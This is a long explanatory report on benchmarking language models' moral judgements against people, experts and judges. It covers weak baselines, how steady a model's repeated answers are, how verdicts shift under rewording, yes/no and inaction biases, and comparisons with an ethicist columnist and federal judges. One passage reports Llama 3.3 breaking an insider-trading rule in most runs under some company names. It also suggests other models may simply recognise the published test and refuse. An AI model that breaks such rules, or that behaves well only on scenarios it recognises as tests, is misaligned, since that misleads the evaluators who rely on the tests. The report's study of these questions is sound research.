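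One of the three collections, made up of news articles, has only about 1.3 human labels per text. In that collection, the three main models ranked between the 75th and 98th percentile on the five themes. Adding a model as a rater doesn't guarantee it a high rank, since GPT-5 mini ranked near the middle on three of the themes in the same collection. Still, the ranks would be easier to trust with a leave-one-out test, which scores each rater against an estimate of the truth made without that rater's labels.

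A model's rank also depends on how many people it is compared with. Six trained coders labelled the collection of Reddit comments, so Claude Sonnet 4 reached the "100th percentile" on three of the five themes by beating six people. A seventh coder from the same population would come first on any one theme 14% of the time by luck. Luck alone is an unlikely explanation, because the three models came first in 8 of 15 comparisons when about 2 would be expected, although these comparisons all involve the same six people. But six coders are too few to show whether a model is better than 90% or 99% of trained coders. On the simpler question of whether a comment had any moral content, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick each ranked last out of seven, at the 14th percentile.

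The method also treats disagreement between coders as error. If one coder consistently marks "authority" only when a writer openly appeals to it, while the others also mark hints, the method will count the strict coder as missing many cases. A different mix of strict and generous coders would change the inferred truth and everyone's error rates, including the model's.

Skorski and Landowska checked whether the models were finding real content by giving an outside expert posts in which a model had marked many more themes than the people had. The expert sided with the model on most of them. Posts selected this way can reveal only what people missed, not what the model missed. Some of the examples are debatable. In one post, the writer asks whether the French president should "dispose of the Algerian dictator" and notes that France did little to support earlier uprisings. No coder marked any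 theme, but Claude marked care, fairness and authority, with the explanation that "dictator" suggests concern for the people he harms. That reading is possible, but the coders had been trained not to speculate about what an author meant. Whether they missed something or followed their instructions depends on how much a coder should infer.

This study tests how well models recognise moral language. A person can see that "Marriage is sacred and should be protected from secular corruption" appeals to sanctity and still think it's completely wrong. A model can therefore outrank people in this study, or even score perfectly, without making a value judgement to compare with theirs.

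### Weak baselines and "superhuman" models

The easiest way to make a model look better than people is to choose people who do the task badly. Calderon and colleagues name this as a possible misuse of their test, and Omar and colleagues measured an extreme case by simulating a model that assigned labels at random. It never passed when people's agreement was above 0.1, but it passed in 62% to 92% of runs when their agreement was below 0.05. People who hardly agree are close to random, so random labels are no worse than theirs. A study can get such a baseline unintentionally, through unclear instructions, low pay or a question on which people's views have nothing in common.

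Claims that a model outperforms people need a stricter test than claims that it can replace them. Calderon and colleagues set the allowance to zero for such claims, because a person's cost has no bearing on who gave the better answer. They also warn against comparing a model with people's mean score. In their example, a model scores 70 on an exam and three people score 80, 80 and 20. The model "outperforms humans" because their mean is 60, but it beat only one of the three. Published results often make this comparison. They cite a study of neurology exam questions in which a model answered 85.0% correctly and the mean human score was 73.8%. Those two numbers don't show how many of the people did better than the model.

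Unlike an exam, a comparison of value judgements has no answer key, and the people who lose are often those who had no part in setting the standard. One variant of the alternative annotator test uses a single expert's labels as the standard and measures whether the model or non-experts come closer to them. The model could win because it judges much as the expert does, because the non-experts were careless, or because they were careful but disagreed with the expert.

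Calderon and colleagues concede that their procedure can't fully prevent comparisons with weak annotators. They ask researchers to report who the annotators were, how they were trained and how well they agreed with each other, and to publish the individual labels so that others can repeat the test.

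## Does a model's steadiness mean that its values are consistent?

Ten ratings of an action from one language model should be compared with ten ratings from one person, because both show repeat variation, which is how much one model or person varies when asked the same question again. Ratings from ten different people show how much people differ from one another. Those ratings often differ by several points, while one model's ten ratings may be almost identical, and readers can easily mistake this for evidence that the model has more consistent values than people do.

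### Ten answers from one model

Schröder and colleagues split 374 people at random between 30 original scenarios and reworded versions of them, and had GPT-4o-mini rate all 60 items ten times on the same scale from −4 to 4. The standard deviation of people's ratings was between 1.0 and 2.9 for every item, while that of the model's ten ratings was below 0.5 for all but three items.

In one scenario, someone closes a lift door before an elderly neighbour can get in. The ratings had a standard deviation of 1.78 across people and 0.19 across the model's ten answers. No person rated the scenario twice, so we don't know how much one person's rating would vary. We can estimate it roughly from Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's retest of sacrificial dilemmas, where about a third of the variance between people was unstable. If that also held for the lift, one person's repeated ratings would have a standard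 deviation of about 1.78 × √(1/3), or 1.0. The model would then be about five times steadier than a person, compared with about nine times if we used the standard deviation across people.

A model's repeat variation also depends on a setting called temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each word. At a temperature of 0, most models give almost exactly the same answer each time they are asked the same question. Lowering the temperature therefore makes the ratings steadier without making the values behind them more consistent.

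Ten repeats can also miss a rare failure. The model's ratings usually varied little, but they varied most for a scenario in which a man gave his coat to someone when it was cold. Those ratings had a mean of 3.04 and a standard deviation of 2.47, which is what nine ratings of about 3.8 and one of −4 would produce. If a model made such an error once in 100 answers, ten repeats would miss it about 90% of the time.

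### When a few words change the meaning

The reworded scenarios kept most of the original words but meant something very different. The table shows average ratings before and after the change.

| Original and reworded action | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Closing a lift door on an elderly neighbour / mosquito | −2.36 → 1.22 | −3.47 → −3.28 |
| Campaigning to release wrongfully / rightfully convicted prisoners | 2.60 → −1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |
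| Finding a briefcase and looking for its owner / key | 3.36 → −0.47 | 3.64 → 3.74 |
| Setting traps to kill stray cats / rats | −2.78 → 1.24 | −3.96 → −1.59 |

Across all 30 scenarios, people's average ratings moved by 2.20 points and the model's by 0.42. The correlation between old and new ratings was 0.54 for people and 0.99 for the model. The instructions had warned that some behaviours would seem strange and that the odd words weren't mistakes.

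The shift in points is better evidence than the correlation of 0.99. Most of the model's ratings were close to 4 or −4, so its correlation would stay near 1 as long as few ratings changed sign. Chance differences between the people who rated each version explain little of the human shift, because each average comes from roughly 190 people and would typically be off by only about 0.15 points.

The model's ten ratings of the mosquito scenario had a standard deviation of 0.6, so it was fairly steady in condemning someone for shutting out an insect. It was steady because it responded to the familiar parts of the sentence, and repeating the question would not have revealed that.

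The result is weaker for the other models. Ratings from Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, moved by 1.18 points, and its correlation of 0.80 was not reliably different from people's. All the models in the study are now old. Newer tests have mostly checked the opposite requirement, that a verdict should stay the same when the meaning does.

### A thousand samples are not a thousand participants

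A very small spread can make a trivial difference look enormous, because psychologists often express the size of an effect as a difference divided by a standard deviation. Suppose that changing an offender's name moves the average rating of an action by 0.3 points. If the model's repeated ratings have a standard deviation of 0.1, the effect is 3 standard deviations, which would be very large in a psychology experiment. If people's ratings have a standard deviation of 2, the same 0.3 points is 0.15 standard deviations, which most psychologists would call small. Researchers who compare a model with people should therefore also report the difference in points.

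Large numbers of samples create a similar problem. With 1,000 answers to each version of the question and a standard deviation of 0.1, even a difference of 0.01 points would be statistically significant. But this would only show that the model responds slightly differently to those two prompts. Answers from a thousand people support a conclusion about the population they were drawn from, while a thousand answers from one model to one prompt only support a conclusion about how that model responds to that prompt.

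The distinction matters even for conclusions about the model alone. Suppose researchers want its average rating over all reasonable ways of wording a question. If they choose *K* wordings at random and ask each one *R* times, their estimate will typically be off by

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_w^2}{K}+\frac{\sigma_r^2}{KR}}$$

where $\sigma_w$ is the spread across wordings and $\sigma_r$ is the repeat variation. Let these be 0.8 and 0.1. Asking one wording a thousand times leaves a typical error of 0.80, because repeats don't reduce the first term. Asking ten wordings once each reduces it to about 0.25, with 990 fewer answers.

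For *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) collected 1.35 million answers from ten recent models but was careful to calculate the margins of error from the number of dilemmas, which was at most 18. The extra answers only made the estimate for each dilemma more precise.

### Changes that shouldn't matter

Researchers can look for hidden instability by changing something that shouldn't affect the verdict. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), van Nuenen and Sachdeva did this with 2,939 conflicts from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. They had another model make small edits, such as changing the weather, or retell the story from a different point of view. They also varied the prompt, for example by asking for the explanation before the verdict or moving the same instructions into the system message, where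 developers usually put standing instructions.

The first row of the table shows how often three identical runs failed to produce the same verdict. The other rows show how often a change altered the verdict.

| | GPT-4.1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | DeepSeek V3 | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change, three runs | 3.9% | 6.2% | 13.4% | 9.8% |
| Small edits | 7.3% | 7.1% | 8.2% | 7.6% |
| Different point of view | 17.2% | 22.8% | 27.0% | 30.2% |
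| Explanation before verdict | 21% | 13% | 27% | 30% |
| Instructions in system message | 39% | 11% | 19% | 21% |

GPT-4.1 was the steadiest model on identical repeats and by far the least steady when the instructions moved. The last two rows come from only 100 stories per model, but the margin of error on the 39% is about 10 points, so the difference from 3.9% is too large to be due to chance.

Within each model, the verdicts that varied most across repeats were also the most likely to change when the researchers edited the story. But even verdicts that hardly varied had a predicted 15% to 25% chance of changing after an edit. A developer could use repeats to find some of the fragile verdicts, but would miss many others.

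Not every change of verdict in the table is a fault. A first-person story is also evidence about the narrator, who chose what to include, so a reader might reasonably judge it differently from a neutral account. A verdict that depends on where the instructions are placed is much harder to defend. But because van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested only models, their results can't show that people would do better.

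Answer labels can have a similar effect. Oh and Demberg (2025) found in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* that models' moral choices changed when the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" became "(A)" and "(B)". They concluded that earlier findings about models' moral judgements could not be upheld.

Newer models have produced mixed results. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) tested five model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on ten pairs of paraphrased scenarios. Every model gave matching verdicts on nine or ten of the pairs. With only ten pairs, however, the margin of error is about 20 percentage points. The study also changed the demographic details of people in ten other scenarios. GPT-5.5 gave inconsistent verdicts on two of these when it answered directly and on one when it reasoned first.

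*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) reports a much larger effect in a scenario that tempts a model to trade on inside information. Llama 3.3 70B broke the rule against insider trading in none of the runs with some company names and in 88.7% of the runs with others. Several other models never broke it under any wording. They may have a firm disposition against insider trading, or their training may have taught them to recognise this published scenario and refuse. As the study points out, the rewordings can't show which explanation is right, because they all keep the scenario's basic structure.

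### Yes, no and doing nothing

A person who approves of a plan should answer "yes" to "Do you approve?" and "no" to "Do you oppose it?" In *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) found that models often fail this check. They compared GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas, then ran further experiments with logically equivalent questions and with everyday conflicts adapted from Reddit.

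The models tended to answer "no" whichever course of action that favoured. According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, reversing the everyday questions shifted answers by an average of 4.6 percentage points for people and between 9.8 and 33.7 points for the models. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) also found a tendency to answer "no", whether "no" meant agreement or disagreement.

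The models also had a strong preference for doing nothing. In dilemmas about helping others, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required them to act. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but they chose it 99.25% of the time when it meant leaving things as they were, such as staying in a hated job that helps many people. People have a bias towards inaction too, but the models' bias was stronger in these experiments.

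The 4.6-point figure is a difference in averages, not the rate at which individual people contradict themselves. One person who switches from approving to disapproving can cancel out another who switches the other way, so people could be quite inconsistent individually and still produce a small average difference. The comparison does show that the models had a systematic lean that people as a group mostly lacked.

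The biases may come from the training that turns a language model into a chatbot. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes a final experiment that compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The chatbot version showed both biases. The version without chatbot training did not, and neither did Centaur, a version trained on data from psychology experiments. This is good evidence about Llama, but other companies train their chatbots differently.

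Huang repeated the test on newer models and separated several causes that a yes-or-no question mixes together. A model may favour the word "no", favour the last option, or tend to agree with whatever the question proposes. Huang varied these features independently, partly by replacing "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored −0.91 without extended reasoning, on a scale where 0 means that reversing the question had no effect and 1 (or −1) is the largest possible effect. Almost all of that effect came from the word "no" and the position of the options. When it reasoned before answering, its score moved 0.70 closer to zero. GPT-5.6 Luna, with its reasoning off, scored only −0.08, but with neutral labels it had a bias of 0.42 towards affirming whatever the question proposed. According to Huang, the usual reversal test missed this because every version of a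 yes-or-no question includes an affirmative answer, so changing the wording or the order of the options can't expose the bias. Claude Opus 5 had only small biases of every kind at its highest reasoning setting.

Despite these biases, a model's view of a dilemma can be fairly consistent even when its yes-or-no answers are not. Huang also had the models rate both courses of action in each dilemma under 24 combinations of scale and wording, and the resulting positions were fairly similar. When models explained their decisions in their own words, a second model's classifications of those decisions typically correlated at 0.87 with the ratings.

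### Comparing a model with one person

In *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024) compared the variation in a model's answers with the variation in one person's. They had GPT-4 generate more than 8,000 questions on over 300 topics, including paraphrases and translations, and checked the English versions by hand. They measured how much a model's answers varied across paraphrases, related questions, translations, and multiple-choice and open-ended formats. For the paraphrases, 81 people each answered every version of the same questions. For the related questions, 84 people each answered several on one topic, such as whether euthanasia is morally acceptable and whether it should be legal. The researchers measured each person's inconsistency before averaging, so disagreement between people didn't count as inconsistency.

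The inconsistency score is 0 for identical answers and reaches about 0.46 when someone switches completely between two answers. On related questions about controversial American topics, people averaged 0.29 and the chat version of Llama 3 averaged 0.19. The other large models were about as consistent as people, or more so. Both people and chat models were very consistent on women's rights and much less so on euthanasia, where Llama 3 scored about 0.4.

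Two features of the design could affect the comparison in opposite directions. People could only answer "yes" or "no", so any change counted in full, while the researchers scored the models on the probability of each answer. A model whose support fell from 60% to 40% would have changed its most likely answer but scored below 0.1. On the other hand, each person answered every paraphrase of a question and could remember their earlier answers, which probably made people look more consistent than if they had answered the paraphrases weeks apart.

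Different answers to related questions can still be consistent. Someone can think euthanasia is wrong and still oppose a legal ban. Moore and colleagues expected some variation for this reason, and describe consistency as necessary but not sufficient for good behaviour. They found the large models fairly consistent across translations too, but had no human baseline for that comparison because it's hard to find people who speak enough of the languages.

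### Changes that may matter

Someone who wouldn't smuggle illegal medicine for a stranger might do it for their own child. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) tested whether 22 models respond to changes like this. They took 302 dilemmas in which one option breaks a moral rule and added as many as three variations of each. One spelled out the benefits of breaking the rule, another vividly described the suffering it would relieve, and the third replaced strangers with family or friends.

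They asked about every version 60 times, varying the question format and the order of the options so that their effects would mostly average out. Nearly all the models became more willing to break the rule, typically by 5 to 15 percentage points. On average, the models responded most to explicit benefits. In a survey on 20 of the dilemmas, 132 people responded least to explicit benefits, which raised their willingness by 8.3 points, compared with 10.5 points for vivid suffering and 12.2 points when the person affected was close to them.

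The researchers combined all 132 people into a single "survey respondent" and compared the share of people who would break the rule with the share of a model's answers that favoured breaking it. This is a reasonable way to test whether a model's answers shift as public opinion does. It can't show how consistent individuals are, because each person saw only one version of each dilemma. If support for smuggling rises from 40% to 52% between versions, perhaps 12% of people would switch to supporting it, or perhaps 30% would switch to supporting it and 18% to opposing it.

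Sauter and Schirmer also conclude that models that agree with people on the original dilemmas don't necessarily respond to changes as people do. GPT-4o-mini matched people on 65% of the original dilemmas, and OpenHermes, a small open model, matched them on 35%. But OpenHermes followed people's shifts more closely for two of the three variations. The conclusion is plausible, but the survey is too small to rank models. If people were evenly divided among the four versions, each version of a dilemma had about 33 answers. The measured shift for one dilemma would typically be off by about 12 points by chance, which is as large as the biggest average shift.

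It's also unclear which responses count as inconsistent. A parent who would smuggle medicine only for their own child may be applying a single principle, that parents owe more to their children than to strangers. Someone who believes nobody may ever break the law would contradict themselves by making the same exception. Researchers therefore need a view about which differences matter morally before they can treat a change of verdict as a fault. Sauter and Schirmer don't settle this question, but they suggest that a legal system might need less sensitivity to context than a personal assistant.

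### What steadiness is worth

The best argument for steadiness is that like cases should be treated alike. If two people make the same complaint on the same day, the outcome shouldn't depend on which official opens the file. A steady model gives both people the same outcome. Its errors are also easier to correct, because an auditor who finds a constant error can fix it everywhere at once, while the lapses of 200 officials have many different causes.

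This argument requires more than low repeat variation. If a model's verdict depends on how people tell their stories, two people with the same complaint can get different verdicts, and the less skilful writer may lose every time. This can happen even if the model always gives the same verdict on the same account.

Steadiness is also a disadvantage when the steady answer is wrong. Suppose 1,000 complaints each have a correct seriousness rating. A different official rates each one, and the officials' errors are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2 points. A model rates every complaint 0.5 points too low. The model will be closer to the correct rating on about 80% of the complaints. But the officials' errors mostly cancel out across the whole set, so their average error will typically be only about 2/√1000, or 0.06 points, while the model's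 will be 0.5 points.

More generally, if judges share a constant error *b* and also make independent errors with a standard deviation of *σ*, their average over *n* cases will typically be off by

$$\sqrt{b^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{n}}$$

Only the second part shrinks as the number of cases grows. The table applies the formula to the complaints. In the last row, a single official is always 1 point too harsh, and the rest of that official's error is random.

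| Who rates the 1,000 complaints | Typical error on one complaint | Typical error of the average |
|---|---|---|
| Many officials with no shared bias | 2.0 | 0.06 |
| A model that is always 0.5 too low | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Many officials who share a bias of 0.8 | 2.2 | 0.80 |
| One official who is always 1 point too harsh | 2.0 | 1.00 |

If the officials share a bias larger than the model's, as they might if they had the same training or live in a society with a common prejudice, the model is better on both measures. It is also better on both than the single harsh official, whose severity doesn't cancel out either. The advantage of human variety therefore depends on many judges whose errors are independent.

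Which column matters depends on what the ratings are for. The error of the average matters for totals, such as how much compensation an agency pays or how many posts a platform removes. If the officials are unbiased, the error of their average falls below the model's once there are more than 16 complaints. For the person who made a complaint, the error on that one complaint matters more, because a rating that is 3 points too low isn't corrected by someone else's being 3 points too high.

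A model can also have a low average error while consistently rating one group too low. If it rates complaints in poor English 1 point too low and an equal number of others 1 point too high, its average error is zero, but everyone in the first group loses. If many independent officials rated the complaints, someone in that group could appeal and perhaps get a better result. The same model would give the same low rating again, and a different model may not help much, since models share many of their errors.

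## Are experts or present decision-makers a better standard than the public?

A hospital may ask a clinical ethicist what to do about a patient who refuses a blood transfusion, and a court has a judge to decide an appeal. Neither would accept the average answer of a few hundred people recruited online. If a model took over some of this work, the ethicist's or the judge's answers would seem a more natural standard than the public's. But the hospital consults the ethicist because it expects her to judge well, while the judge's decision counts even if it is a bad one.

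### What could a moral expert know?

The ethicist may know more facts, such as what the law says about refusing treatment and how patients who refuse usually fare. She may also be better at argument, and notice that a doctor's reason for overriding this patient would apply equally to patients he would leave alone. The most ambitious claim is that she is more likely to be right when she and a layperson have the same facts and still disagree.

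Researchers can check her facts against records and her arguments for contradictions. They can't check her verdicts without relying on somebody else's.

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether anyone's verdicts are better in this sense. C. D. Broad held that moral philosophers have no special information about right and wrong that the public lacks. Peter Singer replied in *Moral Experts* (1972) that philosophers are trained in argument, understand moral concepts and have time to gather facts and think, so it would be surprising if none of this helped them reach sound conclusions. But outsiders can't confirm Singer's view. Someone who knows nothing about meteorology can count how often a forecaster was right about rain, but nobody can keep such a record for moral verdicts. Trained ethicists also disagree with each other about basic principles. Some of them could still be more reliable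 than the public, but a researcher can't tell which ones.

Proposals for artificial moral experts inherit this problem. *Limitations of Computational Morality* points out that they assume both that moral expertise is possible and that machines can have it. According to *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment*, a medical ethicist trained an early system called MedEthEx by rating how strongly four duties, such as respect for autonomy, applied to each possible response to a case, and by saying which response was right. The program then looked for a rule that explained all her verdicts. It needed a definite answer to every case, so it couldn't learn from two ethicists who disagreed, and a perfect score would have meant that it predicted the verdicts of one ethicist.

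In a study published in 2012, Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman tested whether training in philosophy protects people from the obvious error of judging moral scenarios differently depending on their order. They gave professional philosophers and other people similar scenarios in different orders. The scenarios included pushing a man off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley and diverting the trolley with a switch. The order affected the philosophers' verdicts about as much as other people's, and it also affected which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards. In a 2015 follow-up, the effects persisted when the researchers asked participants to reflect carefully, and among philosophers who said they knew the issues well.

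The order of two scenarios doesn't affect whether either act is wrong, so these results are evidence that training doesn't make verdicts immune to irrelevant influences. Philosophers' verdicts could still be better than the public's overall, because philosophers could make fewer mistakes of other kinds and the order effect may be largest for close decisions, where people waver most. The case for an expert baseline is therefore much stronger for facts and arguments than for verdicts.

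### Asking people which answer is better

Researchers without an answer key can still use the moral Turing test that Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser proposed in 2000. As Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues explain in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), a machine passes the original version if people can't tell its moral discourse from a human's. A machine could fail that version by being noticeably better than the human, so Allen, Varner and Zinser also proposed a comparative version. A machine passes this one if people judge its answers to be at least as moral as the human's, which makes the difficulty of the test depend on which human is chosen.

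Aharoni and colleagues asked 68 undergraduates in an introductory philosophy course why each of ten acts was or wasn't wrong, such as robbing someone at gunpoint or wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. Two raters then selected the best answer for each act, partly by how much they agreed with it. GPT-4 answered the same questions once, with a limit of 600 characters. A representative sample of US adults compared the ten pairs of answers without knowing that a computer had written any of them. The abstract gives a sample of 299, but the analysis covers the 286 people who passed the attention and comprehension checks.

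On average, participants agreed with GPT-4 in about two more of the ten pairs than with the student. They rated GPT-4 the more intelligent author in about three more pairs and the more virtuous in about one more, but saw no difference in compassion. GPT-4 therefore passed the comparative test. The researchers describe the overall effect as large, but their measure reflects how consistently participants favoured GPT-4 rather than by how much.

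GPT-4 failed the original test. When the researchers revealed that a chatbot had written one answer in each pair, 80% of participants correctly identified the chatbot's answer more than half the time. Before that, only seven people had suspected that a computer was involved.

Both answers called the robbery wrong. The student wrote that the man "robbed a hard-working person", and GPT-4's answer mentioned the victim's "right to safety and personal autonomy". Because the verdicts were the same, a preference for GPT-4's answer is evidence of skill in argument or writing.

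*Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), a reply in the same journal, attributes the preference to style. This is plausible given the original data: GPT-4's answers were 25% longer on average, and about 70% of participants mentioned length and word choice when asked how the two kinds of answer differed. But participants were asked this after learning that a chatbot was involved, and a longer answer can also contain a better reason. Aharoni and colleagues note that style and content are hard to separate, because people infer what a message means partly from its wording.

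An experiment with older models offers some evidence against a simple version of the style explanation. In *A moral Turing test*, Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026) showed people justifications written by humans and by two GPT-3.5 models. Length, typos and the use of "I" affected who people thought had written a justification, but didn't directly predict whether they agreed with it. People agreed less with answers they believed a machine had written, whoever the real author was. But agreeing with an answer is different from rating its quality, so style could still have affected the ratings of GPT-4. To separate the effects of style and content, researchers would need to rewrite the students' reasons in GPT-4's style, and GPT-4's in the students', and ask new participants to choose.

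Style can influence a score even when no person does the rating. *Are LLMs Complicated Ethical Dilemma Analyzers?* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2025) scored models on 51 research ethics cases by how closely the text of their answers resembled an expert's published opinion. It also collected answers from four laypeople, who did much worse than the models on measures of shared wording but about as well on a measure of similar meaning. An answer could share most of the expert's vocabulary and still recommend the opposite. Language models had first reorganised the experts' opinions under fixed headings, which may have made those opinions more like the models' answers.

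### One newspaper ethicist

Danica Dillion, who led the 2023 comparison that found a correlation of 0.95, later worked with Debanjan Mondal, Niket Tandon and Kurt Gray to test models against more demanding baselines. In the first part of their 2025 study, participants compared a GPT model's moral explanations with those of a representative sample of Americans. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds* reports that participants rated the model's explanations as slightly more morally correct, trustworthy and thoughtful.

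The second part compared GPT-4o with Kwame Anthony Appiah, a philosopher who answers readers' dilemmas in the New York Times column The Ethicist. Across 50 dilemmas, 900 people rated GPT-4o's advice higher than Appiah's on almost every measure, with no significant difference in nuance. Scientific American quotes the researchers' conclusion that models have "in some respects achieved human-level expertise in moral reasoning". It also quotes the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who would take such findings with "a grain of salt" because the column's questions are so difficult.

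The number of raters makes the comparison with Appiah precise, but he is only one expert. Another philosopher might have done better or worse, and adding more raters wouldn't show which. He also writes for newspaper readers, who may want something different from what a hospital committee wants. An earlier study, *ChatGPT's advice is perceived as better than that of professional advice columnists* (Howe, Fay and colleagues, 2023), covered a wider range of writers by taking 50 questions from ten advice columns. Its 404 participants found ChatGPT's advice more balanced, complete and empathetic than the columnists', but most advice columnists are not ethicists.

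In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) addressed several of these problems while keeping Appiah as the baseline. They chose 20 of his columns published after GPT-4's release, because some columns in the GPT-4o study could have been in that model's training data. They gave GPT-4 one of his replies as an example, to make the two styles more alike. 100 laypeople, 69 business students, and 17 academics and clergy with expertise in ethics then judged the advice without knowing whether Appiah or GPT-4 had written it.

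When participants rated the advice separately, they rated GPT-4's 0.11 points more useful on a seven-point scale, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When they had to choose between the two replies, they preferred GPT-4's 57% of the time (59.6% for laypeople, 51.3% for business students and 55.5% for ethics experts). So few experts made that choice that their true preference for GPT-4 could be anywhere from about 34% to 75%. These results are decent evidence that people find the two sources about equally useful, but we can learn little from them about whether experts can see faults in GPT-4's advice that laypeople miss.

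A larger experiment by the same team shows that the result can depend on whether participants know the source of each reply. Participants who saw both replies without labels chose Appiah's 46.3% of the time, while others who saw the same replies with labels chose his 53.2% of the time. A study that discloses the source can therefore report a small win for the expert where a blind study reports a small win for the model.

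### Picked answers and new scenarios

*Discerning What Matters* used both laypeople and philosophers as baselines for language models, and divided moral skill into five tasks. Each respondent read a scenario, listed its morally relevant features, weighted them, explained why they mattered, reached a conclusion and said what further information would help. Lay assessors then compared pairs of responses and chose the better one for each task. The models were Llama 3.3, GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3, Gemini 1.5 Flash, o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, all of which newer models have since replaced.

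The researchers turned these choices into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each respondent *A* a strength $\beta_A$ such that

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_A-\beta_B)}}$$

The lay responses have a strength of 0, so a model with a strength of 0.33 would win 58% of its comparisons with them, and one with a strength of −0.35 would win 41%.

The first experiment used 12 scenarios from published papers and 590 assessors. No model did significantly worse than the laypeople on any task, and models did significantly better in 13 of the 30 combinations of model and task. The second used 12 new scenarios and 586 assessors. The researchers started from an unpublished collection of true-to-life stories, had GPT-4o remove morally loaded language, and kept irrelevant details. This time, three of the six models did worse than laypeople at finding the relevant features.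 The table gives the estimated chance that assessors would prefer each model's list of features to the lay one. A dash means no significant difference.

| | Published scenarios | New scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | – |
| o1 | 56% | – |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | – | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | – | – |

Claude and Gemini also did worse at weighting the features. On the other three tasks, no model did significantly worse than laypeople, and Gemini did better at identifying missing information. The researchers conclude that published scenarios make models look better than they are by pointing out what matters. A story written to test views on lying will mention the lie prominently, whereas in a real office the lie may come up in passing among unrelated details.

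This explanation is plausible, but other things changed between the experiments. Models could have seen the published scenarios in training. New laypeople wrote the second set of answers, and since every score is relative to theirs, better lay answers would have made all the models look worse. The smaller differences are also uncertain. By a rough calculation from the number of comparisons, a model's probability of winning must be below about 45% for the result to be unlikely to be due to chance. Claude is clearly below that, Gemini is right at the limit, and DeepSeek is not below it, although the paper reports all three results as significant.

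The human answers weren't typical either. Each scenario had about five or six lay responses, and the researchers kept only the best. They discarded responses of a word or two and, where several good ones remained, chose the one with the most extensive and persuasive justifications. They always used the models' first responses. If the quality of lay answers follows a bell curve, the best of five or six will typically be about 1.2 standard deviations above the average, which is better than almost 90% of individual answers. A model that ties with such answers is doing much better than a typical layperson, and a model that loses to them may also be doing much better.

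Selection also makes the study's most surprising result harder to interpret, that professional philosophers did no better than laypeople on any of the tasks. Twelve philosophers each responded to three scenarios, so the researchers had only three philosophers' responses per scenario to choose from. The best of three is typically about 0.85 standard deviations above the average. The answers selected from laypeople and philosophers could therefore be equally good even if the average philosopher's answer were about a third of a standard deviation better than the average layperson's.

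The assessors who judged the responses were laypeople too. If philosophers notice considerations that laypeople overlook, the assessors may not have given them credit for it. The assessors' choices also weren't very consistent. On average, 73% of them agreed with the majority about which response was better. The researchers take this as a sign of good consistency, but with about nine assessors per comparison, people choosing at random would agree with the majority about 64% of the time.

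The tie between philosophers and laypeople has at least three possible explanations. Philosophers may have no special skill at these tasks, the selection may have hidden their skill, or the assessors may not have recognised it. Having a panel of philosophers judge the same answers would help test the last explanation, but the panel might merely prefer answers that sound like its own.

### Judges, students and GPT-4o

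Researchers can study judges' decisions without asking anyone to rate them, by changing one feature of a case and seeing whether the outcome changes. Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, did this with 31 US federal judges, who each decided a simulated appeal in a war crimes case. The researchers varied whether a weak precedent supported the lower court's decision and whether the defendant was a sympathetic figure, which was legally irrelevant.

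Law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more than the defendant. It had no detectable effect, while the rate at which judges upheld the lower court's decision differed by 45 percentage points between the two defendants. In their written reasons, the judges discussed the precedent and didn't mention the defendant's character.

Spamann and Klöhn later gave the experiment to 91 students at elite US law schools and found the opposite pattern (*Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making*, 2024). Posner and Saran then repeated the experiment with GPT-4o (*Judge AI*, 2025).

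| Who decided the appeal | Did precedent matter? | Did sympathy matter? |
|---|---|---|
| 31 federal judges | No detectable effect | Yes, strongly |
| 91 law students | Yes, strongly | No strong effect |
| GPT-4o | Yes, strongly | No |

GPT-4o behaved like the students and unlike the judges. It still did so when Posner and Saran asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule, or told it to take sympathy into account. It sometimes mentioned the sympathetic facts but treated them as legally irrelevant.

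GPT-4o's answers are the same in all three comparisons, but how well it does depends on the baseline. It matches the students, who are among the best-trained young lawyers in the country, but it fails to reproduce how real courts decide when it is compared with the judges. It also comes closer than the judges do to what the law professors predicted.

Posner and Saran interpret their result in *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a blog post that the chatbot Claude drafted and they edited. They argue that if experienced judges are better at the job than students, resembling students is a limitation. Experienced judges may have learned when following precedent strictly would be unjust. The paper on law students describes the same response to sympathy as "bias". A Washington Post column quoted by the University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran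 Featured in Washington Post* said the result shows either that human judges are fallible or that they have superior wisdom.

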